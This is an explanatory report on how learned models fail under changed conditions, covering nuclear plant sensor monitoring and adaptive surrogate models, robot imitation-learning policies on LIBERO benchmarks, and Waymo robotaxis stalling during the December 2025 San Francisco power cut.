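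Comparing several sensors that measure the same quantity avoids false alarms after a power uprate, because their readings all change together. However, it misses faults that affect all the sensors in the same way. The NRC's review cites one known case, at the Millstone 3 plant in 1987, when oil leaked from a group of pressure transmitters and their readings all drifted in the same direction. A model that relates pressure to other quantities could have detected the drift, but it is also more likely to err when changes in how the plant runs alter those relations.

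The operator of the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina told the NRC before the 2000 evaluation that it had used on-line monitoring for eight years, taking a weighted average of redundant sensors. EPRI later reported that British Energy aimed to extend on-line calibration monitoring to nearly 2,500 transmitters. NRC staff have since evaluated another report on the technique, from Analysis and Measurement Services. This is evidence that nuclear operators and regulators take the technique seriously, but it does not show how many false alarms followed plant changes.

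### A reactor model in an unfamiliar regime

Kernel regression estimates the present state of a plant. A thermal-hydraulic surrogate model forecasts how temperatures, pressures and flows will develop, much faster than a detailed physical simulation. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) tested surrogate models on measurements taken every second from a laboratory loop in South Korea, rather than from a power plant. The loop has the main components of a pressurised-water reactor, including a vessel, steam generators and a pressuriser.

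The researchers trained seven kinds of model on 8,410 seconds of data from normal operation, power reductions and simulated emergencies in which the loop lost its power supply. Each model received 60 seconds of readings from 105 channels and forecast 77 quantities for the next 10 seconds. The best model was a temporal Fourier neural operator, which learns to convert one stretch of readings into the next. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on two conditions absent from the training data.

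One test used a reactor vessel with a heat pipe inserted into its upper part. The pipe gave heat a new way out and changed the relation between temperature, pressure and flow, so the test largely involved concept shift. The other test used the original equipment but followed an unfamiliar schedule of power and flow, which was closer to covariate shift.

Across both tests, the frozen model's average absolute error was 7.06, compared with 2.91 on the original records. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss of accuracy, because the model had trained on the original records. Both figures average errors in temperature, pressure and flow, each in its own units, so they have no physical unit, and quantities with large numerical values count for more.

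The average combines very different errors from the two tests. The frozen model should have given the same forecasts each time the researchers repeated a test, and if it did, the published mean and standard deviation imply an error of about 10 in one test and 4 in the other. The larger error probably came from the heat pipe test, because a model of the original type had an error of 8.60 in that test when the first replacement took over. If so, the frozen model forecast fairly well under an unfamiliar schedule but badly when the equipment changed.

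### Testing an update before using it

Lim and colleagues warn that a model retrained on every new reading can learn a sensor fault, fit the last few minutes too closely or lose accuracy under earlier conditions. In their system, the model in service keeps forecasting while a separate program trains possible replacements. When the measurements arrive, the program calculates the forecast error and treats an average of 5 as a warning and 8 as critical. Four successive warnings can trigger a small adjustment to the current model. Two successive critical errors, or a longer run of warnings with other evidence of a shift, can lead the program to train replacements on old and new data.

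A replacement then runs alongside the current model for two evaluation windows. It takes over only if it reduces average error by at least 0.02 without increasing the largest errors, the share of warnings or the number of physically implausible forecasts. If the new model later produces invalid numbers or too many implausible values, the program restores the last stable model. Lim and colleagues also designed a rule to restore the old model after persistent critical errors, but disabled it in these tests.

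They compared seven versions of this arrangement. In some, agents built on large language models diagnosed the errors and recommended what to do, but the final decision always followed the fixed rules. The table shows five of the seven versions, with the root-mean-square error in the last column.

| Version | Average error | Windows above warning level | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
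| No adaptation | 7.06 | 56.8% | 35.38 |
| Scheduled background retraining | 6.96 | 54.1% | 35.19 |
| Fixed rules only | 6.54 | 46.4% | 34.60 |
| One agent, consulted at selected points | 6.24 | 43.5% | 34.09 |
| Five agents, consulted at every step | 5.72 | 35.8% | 33.18 |

The best version reduced the average error by 19%, but the error stayed above the warning level. Its root-mean-square error fell by only about 6%, so adaptation did little to reduce the largest errors. The five-agent version clearly beat the frozen model in these tests, but the uncertainty ranges of the adaptive versions overlapped. With two test conditions and three repeats of each, the data cannot establish that the agents improved on the fixed rules.

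The updated models did not lose accuracy on the original records. Their average error there was 1.96, compared with 2.91 for the frozen model. This gap suggests that the frozen model still had room to improve on familiar data, so part of the updated models' gain in the new conditions may have come from further training or a better type of model.

The checks also assume that the sensor readings are correct, because they compare each forecast with the measured value. If a temperature sensor drifted, a replacement model trained on its readings would predict those readings better and could pass every check. The program would then install a model that had learned the sensor's error. A plant using this method would still need an independent check on its sensors, such as periodic manual calibration.

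### Accident data from simulators

Lim and colleagues could safely cut the power to their laboratory loop, but nobody can melt fuel or break a main coolant pipe in a working reactor to collect training data. The few real accidents happened in particular plants and followed particular sequences, so they cannot supply the thousands of varied examples a neural network needs. Developers therefore use simulators, which calculate a plant's behaviour from physical equations and can run the same type of accident with different timings and severities.

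NRC staff tried this approach for less severe failures in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia et al., 2025), using an operator-training simulator of a boiling-water reactor. They trained a fault detector on about four hours of steady operation at full power. They trained a second model to identify six malfunctions of the pumps that circulate water through the core, using 500 simulated examples of each. The models worked well on those malfunctions.

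Both models did worse on a leaking heat-exchanger tube, which was not in their training data. Villarreal and colleagues attribute this to their choice of seven input readings, which did not capture the leak's effects well enough. The identifying model also could not have classified the leak correctly, because it could only output one of the six malfunctions it was trained on.

This was a shift from one simulated fault to another, whereas use in a real plant would add differences between the simulator and the plant. The training runs all started from the same state, and each malfunction began instantaneously, five seconds into the run. A real pump seal may wear gradually while the plant's power changes and its sensors drift. The simulator's equations also simplify the physics, and its settings may not match a particular plant after years of repairs.

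The gap between simulator and plant can cause both false alarms and missed faults. Suppose a simulator's normal temperature is 2 °C lower than the plant's, and a detector raises an alarm when a reading differs from the simulator's normal by 1 °C. In the plant, the alarm will sound continuously. If engineers raise the threshold to 3 °C, the alarm will stop, but the detector will miss a fault that cools the water by 2 °C, because the reading will then match the simulator's normal temperature. Testing the detector on more simulated data would reveal neither problem, because the test data contain the same 2 °C error as the training data.

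Readings from a real plant can reveal an offset of this kind under normal conditions. Idaho National Laboratory told the NRC's 2026 meeting that it had obtained more than 1,000 sensor-hours of real data from utilities to test its monitoring algorithms. Laboratory loops can supply real measurements of some accident conditions, but at a different scale and usually without nuclear fuel. For severe accidents, developers can compare simulators with experiments and the limited records of past accidents. They lack a large set of real examples for measuring a model's error, so the size of the gap between simulator and plant is least certain in severe accidents, where an error would matter most.

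### The regulators' position

The joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC offers principles but imposes no requirements. It gives two reasons a model may need maintenance. In data drift, the original data no longer represent operating conditions. In model drift, which is close to concept shift, the model no longer represents the process itself. The regulators recommend considering automated monitoring for both, but warn that retraining can cause overfitting or introduce new biases. They also urge care when a model moves to a new setting, such as when a fire-detecting camera trained for an auxiliary building is later installed in a room with safety equipment.

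The regulators sort uses of AI by the consequences of failure and by how much the AI can do without a person. Where a failure could significantly affect safety, the least demanding case is when people have time to verify the output before acting on it. If people lack that time, the AI must work correctly or a more robust system must limit the harm. The regulators knew of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they doubted that testing alone could provide enough assurance. They therefore suggest combining AI with the simplest possible conventional technology, for example to keep its outputs within a safe range. For some uses, they consider the possible consequences so severe that an operator would find AI very hard to justify.

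An international exercise for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reached similar conclusions in 2026. Regulators, operators and technologists worked through a mock case in which AI looked for anomalies in live plant data. They suggested tight boundaries to keep a model from operating beyond the conditions of its training. For high-stakes decisions, they wanted independent barriers, which could include checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model (*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, Nuclear News, 2026). Tight boundaries would have prevented the false alarm in the uprate example, but the plant would then have had no on-line check of its sensors until someone updated the model.

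The NRC has not proposed separate AI regulations. On its web page about AI, it describes its existing framework as generally sufficient, with some areas that may need clarification. The NRC is also working with French and German bodies on language processing for regulatory documents such as event reports, not on plant control. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported possible gaps in 71 NRC guides and a recommendation for new guidance on testing for rare events. His working group preferred guidance for particular uses over new regulations, and observed that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether a submission is complete.

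Dennis cites the evaluation of 2000 and the 2006 review as precedents for modern AI. These precedents fit sensor monitoring well but are harder to apply to a model that keeps changing. The 2000 requirements include verified software and procedures that control changes to the algorithm. Lim and colleagues' five-agent version replaced its forecasting model 13 times in total across six runs, each covering less than an hour of data. The three regulators warn that evidence of an adaptive model's performance can quickly become obsolete. To use such a system for a safety-related task, an operator would have to justify the replacement procedure as well as the original model.

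## Robot control policies when the scene changes slightly

A robot's actions affect its next inputs, so a small error can grow within a single task, even if nothing else in the room has changed. A reactor forecast, by contrast, has an effect only if someone acts on it. Most evidence on how learned controllers handle a changed scene comes from simulated tests of research models.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

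A policy is a function that takes a robot's sensor readings and returns its next action. In imitation learning, an expert, usually a person, performs a task many times while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the expert's commands. Developers then train a model to predict the expert's command at each moment from the images and joint positions.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Developers start with a model that already relates pictures to text and train it further on robot demonstrations. *ResWAM* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual control cycle, in which the model receives the current images, the robot's position and the instruction, and returns a short sequence of commands called an action chunk. The robot carries out the whole chunk before the model receives new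 images. With longer chunks, the model makes fewer decisions per task but has fewer chances to correct a movement that is going wrong.

### Why errors compound

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so they contain few examples of recovery. For example, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The trained controller often got stuck against obstacles because no example showed how to get free, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not help.

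A control policy trained on an expert's demonstrations causes its own covariate shift. Its training inputs come from situations the expert reached, but in use its own actions determine which situations it reaches, and this changes the input distribution, P(x).

Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much harm this can do in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then

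J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The theorem assumes that each step's penalty is between 0 and 1 and that the task behaves the same way in training and in use. In the theorem, ε is the policy's true error rate in situations the expert encounters, which a small test may estimate badly. The theorem assumes nothing about what the policy does after its first error, so it covers the worst case, in which every later step also goes wrong.

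The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because a longer task offers more chances for a first error and leaves more steps for that error to affect. The bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with T². On other tasks a policy can do much better because it returns to familiar situations by itself.

### A task with 400 steps

Suppose a robot needs 400 steps to move a part from a tray to a machine. At each step there is a small chance p of a fatal error, such as dropping the part, after which the task cannot succeed. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

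(1 − p)^400

The table also gives the average number of steps lost, counting the fatal step and every step after it. The figures are invented.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | Chance of success | Average steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 67% | 71 |
| 1% | 2% | 303 |

A policy that avoids fatal errors at 99% of steps almost never finishes a 400-step task. The average number of steps lost to fatal errors grows roughly with the square of the task's length. At a 0.1% chance of a fatal error per step, a 200-step task loses 19 steps on average and a 400-step task loses 71, nearly four times as many.

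By the same arithmetic, a slight change in the scene can cause a large drop in the success rate. A policy that completes 95% of its 400-step tasks makes an error that causes the task to fail at about 0.013% of steps. If a new camera angle makes such errors ten times as likely, the policy still avoids them at almost 99.9% of steps, but it completes only 60% of its tasks.

Real errors are rarely independent, and they are not always fatal. A gripper that closes a few millimetres off centre may still hold the part, or it may leave the part tilted and make the next movement harder. Assuming that errors are independent and always fatal is too pessimistic in the first case and too optimistic in the second.

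### Collecting corrections where the policy goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations. They then let the policy control the robot and record the situations it reaches, including the bad ones. For each situation, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the policy on all of them and repeat the cycle. They keep the policy that performs best on validation data.

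With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy over the situations reached during the rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is at most about 5. For 400 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the main term is then 2, compared with 160 for T²ε in the first bound.

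If a wrong action breaks the part, even an expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and DAgger's bound again grows with the square of T. The bound is therefore no improvement for the fatal errors in the 400-step example. The guarantee also requires a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks generally do not have.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A human expert supplied the steering. With ordinary imitation, extra demonstration laps did not improve the driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. The method is riskier on a real robot than in a game, because someone has to let an unfinished policy make mistakes near equipment and people, although the expert can share control in the early rounds.

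Both bounds count each action as right or wrong, which suits discrete actions such as pressing a button better than continuous ones such as driving a motor. A learned motor command will almost always differ slightly from the expert's, so ε would be close to 1 and the first bound would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) measures the size of the differences instead. It proves that on some apparently harmless tasks, the policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's own path by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

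Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different training loss can remove the penalty for longer tasks when actions are discrete, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). For continuous control, the paper argues that changing the learning procedure is not enough and proposes action chunks and more exploratory demonstrations.

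### The simulated tests of 2025

This theory applies even when the scene does not change. When it does change, the policy starts with unfamiliar inputs and can then add errors of its own. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems together on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a pot on a stove. By 2025 many policies completed more than 90% of its tasks. Those scores are little evidence of how well the policies handle changed conditions, because the test scenes differ from the training scenes only in slightly shifted object positions.

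Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies in *LIBERO-Plus* by making seven kinds of change to the scenes the policies had trained on. The table gives the success rates of four of them. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a wrist camera and an external camera, and the second column shows a version without the wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
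| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Outside camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Image noise or blur | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

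Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance the most. A policy that has learned to match positions in the image to positions on the table will reach for the wrong place once the camera has moved. Not all of the changes were small, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. Some tests turned the camera by 2° to 10°, as someone might by bumping its stand, but others moved it farther than a bump would, by 15° to 75° around the scene or up to twice as far away.

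Several policies coped well with new backgrounds, and those with a wrist camera performed nearly as well under new lighting. The wrist camera keeps a close view of the gripper and the object. With the outside camera's picture replaced by a black image, three of the wrist-camera policies still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks.

Rewording the instruction also had fairly little effect, but this reflected a weakness, because the policy could identify the task from the familiar scene and made little use of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

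Two changes at once usually reduced performance more than the separate losses would suggest. This matters outside the simulator, where a camera knocked out of place may also be dirty or badly lit.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported worse results in *LIBERO-PRO*, which tests OpenVLA, π0 and its successor, π0.5. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time in the standard scenes, but success often fell to zero when the researchers moved the objects or altered the task. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units, while π0.5 still succeeded some of the time up to about 0.4. Changing the objects' appearance or the wording of the instructions reduced success less.

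The failures suggest that the policies had learned to reach for a familiar spot instead of locating the object. When the robot was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, it reached for the place where the bottle used to stand. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. The bottle had always stood in almost the same place in the training scenes, so a policy that finds the bottle in the image and one that reaches for the usual spot would both match those demonstrations, much as one line fitted both towns in the heating example.

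Zhou and colleagues conclude that high scores on LIBERO largely reflect memorisation. That seems right for the older policies, but π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of one group of tasks after the objects were moved, so it had learned more than a fixed path.

### How newer policies compare

Scores on LIBERO-Plus rose considerably in 2026. In the 2025 study, the best policy not trained on changed scenes completed 69.6% of the benchmark's 10,030 altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a newer policy that scored 96.8% on the ordinary tasks. Fan and colleagues report 81.1% for their policy, ResWAM, which also learns to predict how the scene will change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest figure, 87.8%, for a policy that scored 98.2% in the original scenes. Its developers trained it on ordinary demonstrations, yet it succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a new starting pose, the change that had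 caused most policies to fail a year earlier.

Most of these scores come from the policies' own developers, whose results for other people's policies disagree with one another. Fan and colleagues list π0.5 at 65.8%. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists it at 84.6%, and ΔWAM's 2.1-point lead over it implies 85.7%. Different training or settings may explain the gap, but it is larger than most of the differences between policies in these papers.

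Camera changes remain difficult. ResWAM succeeded in 52.3% of those tasks, and the new policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* in only 9.8%. More varied training data helps a great deal. Fei and colleagues retrained one policy on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 58.1% to 95.4%. After such training a moved camera is no longer much of a shift, so these results show the value of covering a change in advance but not how a policy would respond to an unanticipated one. Varied data is also not always enough. The policy in the 2025 study improved only from 21.7% to 30.3% on new starting poses.

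*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) varies both when and how far the camera moves. The policy X-VLA succeeded 11 to 22 percentage points more often when the camera moved partway through a task than when it moved at the start. When the camera moved at the start, X-VLA failed in 987 cases, and in 516 of them the arm never came near the object. When the camera moved later, the arm had often already completed the hardest part of the approach, so there were fewer steps left in which it could fail.

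Current policies do less well on a harder set of tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran seven policies 93,800 times with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs, but in only 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Covering part of the image lowered success the most on average, and adding irrelevant objects lowered it the least. Every policy also succeeded less often as the delay between command and movement grew. At a delay of five steps, success rates were only 16% to 45% of their normal level.

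Average scores hid large differences between the policies. The next table gives success as a share of each policy's undisturbed score.

| Disturbance and policy | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Motion blur, TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |
| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | near zero | near zero |

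π0.5's success rate fell with each increase in blur and ended close to zero. TBD-VLA lost a third of its success under the mildest blur but no more when the blur was tripled, so something other than blur may have contributed to that loss. A single irrelevant clause in the instruction made OpenVLA-OFT fail almost every time, while five of the other policies kept about 60% to 73% of their success with the same clauses. Chen and colleagues count a task as either done or failed, so a run that almost succeeds scores the same as one that never starts.

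### Tests on real robots

Fan and colleagues tested five policies on a real arm, with 30 runs for each of three tasks and no deliberate change to the scene. ResWAM succeeded in 80% of runs and π0.5 in 70%. Stacking three blocks was the hardest task, and their success rates on it were 53% and 43%. The researchers saw π0.5 and another policy make small errors and fail to correct them, such as slipping slightly on a drawer handle or placing a block a few millimetres out of line. The drawer then stayed open or the tower fell. These errors compounded as the theory describes, even though the scene was familiar.

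*WLA³* (2026) tested its policy on six tasks with a real AgiBot G1 robot, using unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds. The policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs, compared with 66.2% for π0.5. These averages suggest that current policies can tolerate some change outside the simulator, but without matching runs in the original scene, they cannot show how much the changes lowered the success rate.

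Real cameras can also remove a shift before it reaches the policy. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), researchers trained four policies on a low-cost arm and then cut the room light to about an eleventh of its original level. The camera images were barely darker, so the 80 runs tested the cameras' automatic adjustment more than the policies. A light meter would have greatly overstated the change in the policies' input. A simulator that darkens the image directly provides a harder test. Small trials like this one also settle little, because one extra failure in a block of ten runs changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

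Operators cannot count on a learned failure monitor to catch the policy's mistakes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor left unchanged after a switch of task or policy version ranked failures little better than chance.

None of these studies followed a robot at work in a warehouse, factory, substation or nuclear site, so their results do not show how often robots fail in such places. A factory can bolt down the camera, control the light and deliver each part to the same position, which prevents many of the changes that reduced success most in the simulator. A robot that inspects a substation outdoors has a new viewpoint every time it moves, and its operators cannot control the weather or the light. Mistakes also have worse consequences at work. The simulator puts every object back after a failed run, but a robot that drops a part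 into a machine starts its next run in a scene that no demonstration covered.

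## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions. A few held up fire crews and an ambulance. The simulated robot arms had failed in scenes unlike their demonstrations, but Waymo had designed its cars to handle a dark traffic light. Waymo attributed the problem to the number of cars that met dark lights at the same time.

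### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local customers of the utility PG&E (Fortune, 2025). The table combines three records of what followed. The first is Waymo's (2026) answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The second is the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. The third is the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

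| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo's own sites have lost power, and it starts calling some cars back |
| 17:00 | Cars' requests for help rise well above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine |
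| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo restarted the service on Sunday, except in areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that fit the Commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that the total may include ordinary waits in traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure matches the number of stops, not cars.

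The city identified the locations of 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one driverless car, and in seven a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram. The city believes it missed many others because its staff were too busy to write reports.

### Waymo's explanation

Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but in uncertain cases a car may send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits for a reply. These workers advise the car but do not steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

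Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the power cut, says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But so many cars sent requests for confirmation at around the same time that a backlog formed, and some were left waiting in the road. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

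A company can share a small remote staff among many cars as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide and 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly 43 cars per worker. During the power cut, many cars requested help at the same time. Each car encountered dark signals more often than usual, a covariate shift within the conditions its designers had planned for, but the remote staff probably received far more requests per hour than ever before.

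### How a queue runs out of control

Suppose ten workers answer requests, each taking one minute on average, so together they can answer 600 an hour. Each car in the blackout meets ten dark signals an hour and asks for help at 6% of them. (All these figures are invented.) Then

requests per hour = cars × 10 × 0.06

If requests arrive at random and the time per answer varies randomly, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait as

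average wait = C / (capacity − requests per hour)

where C is the probability that a new request finds all ten workers busy. The result is in hours, which the table converts to seconds and minutes.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50% | under 1 second |
| 800 | 480 | 80% | 12 seconds |
| 900 | 540 | 90% | 40 seconds |
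| 950 | 570 | 95% | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 990 | 594 | 99% | nearly 10 minutes |
| 1,200 | 720 | 120% | grows without limit |

Going from 500 to 800 cars adds about 12 seconds to the wait, while going from 950 to 990 adds eight minutes, because the denominator in the formula approaches zero. These are long-run averages, so a surge that lasted only an hour would not build up the full ten-minute wait.

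Above 600 requests an hour, the wait has no long-run average because the backlog keeps growing. With 1,200 cars, it grows by 120 requests an hour, so a request made after one hour waits about 12 minutes and one made after two hours waits about 24. If requests then fell back to 480 an hour, the staff would need another two hours to clear the 240 still waiting.

An engineer who tested this arrangement in an outage with 500 cars would have seen almost no delay, and so would have had little warning of the delays with 1,200. Adding cars to the fleet has the same effect as a larger blackout, so a check that was harmless with few cars can overload the staff as the fleet grows, even if the software and the streets stay the same.

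The cars queue for help only because they share their human helpers. Tesla's ride-hailing cars in California each have a person in the driver's seat, and a Tesla representative said in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) that their trips continued without interruption.

### Stops that a backlog does not explain

Waymo's timeline does not explain all of the stops. A Waymo car was in the way at the substation at 14:20, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, but Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, testified that problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

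Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended the service. This may be partly because Waymo let passengers finish trips already under way. Empty cars also had to find somewhere to park or drive back to their depots, often past more dark signals. Stopping new bookings therefore reduced the number of requests only gradually.

Outside experts first suspected the mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile service, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* stated that the cars lost contact with their base when 5G failed. Waymo does not mention losing contact. It says its staff received unusually many requests, which is hard to reconcile with a complete breakdown of communication, but a patchy network could have delayed the answers and lengthened the queue. Waymo has not published connection records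 that would settle this. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service and blamed regulators for requiring a connection.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith offers several further possibilities, which he labels speculation. For example, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed its queue badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Smith also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Mission Local described groups of up to five robotaxis at street corners.

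Cars that block one another would make the queue in the example worse, because the formula assumes that every answer frees a car. If a worker answers the car at the back of a line before the cars ahead have moved, it still can't move and may have to ask again. If this happened with a fifth of all answers, the ten workers would free only 480 cars an hour instead of 600. They could not keep up with 540 new requests an hour, which previously meant a 40-second wait. Each stopped car also adds to the traffic around the next one, which may give that car a new reason to ask for help.

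Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, disagreed because California often loses power. "This is not an edge case," she told Axios. She is right about the power cut, and Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals. But it seems not to have calculated how a blackout would affect the whole fleet, which it could have done without knowing when or where the next one would come.

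### What Waymo has and has not disclosed

At the Commission's conference in January 2026, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stopped. When the judge asked whether the number alone was a trade secret, the lawyer said it was, because competitors could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the number of stops.

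Waymo's published answers still do not say how many requests for confirmation there were, how long staff took to answer them, how many different cars stopped, or where and for how long they stopped. Waymo reports such details to the Commission in confidence, so the city cannot see them. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Without the request and response times, nobody outside the company can test its explanation against a queue model like the one above.

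Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings does not give the share of crossings at which a car asked for help, because staff answered some requests within two minutes and some of the stops were unrelated to signals.

### Software changes and a second jam

Waymo told the Commission that it had made two changes by the end of January. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. In the example, halving the share of crossings at which cars ask for help would reduce 720 requests an hour to 360, well within capacity. However, cars would also cross more dark junctions without a person checking, and Waymo has not published any measurements of how safely they do so.

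These changes deal with dark signals, but other events can also strand many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed the congestion.

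The city's inquiry had ended without action against the company. San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because that power belongs to the state. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record only that the committee heard the matter and filed it. After the July jam, the mayor asked California's transportation secretary for stricter standards during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews.

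### One failure reaching several systems

The blackout cut power to Waymo's own sites as well as to traffic lights. The city's emergency line received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Some of the same dispatchers also had to ring Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They called it 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent most of that time on hold, including during one call that lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline too. When nobody came to move a car, firefighters and other city staff sometimes moved it themselves, although they were already unusually busy.

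PJM faced a similar problem during Winter Storm Elliott, when the same cold raised demand and disabled power stations. Waymo's remote staff were also a kind of reserve, and the power cut both increased the need for them and made delays more harmful. It also hampered the response at the burning substation, where firefighters had to spend time moving a Waymo car so that other crews could get in.

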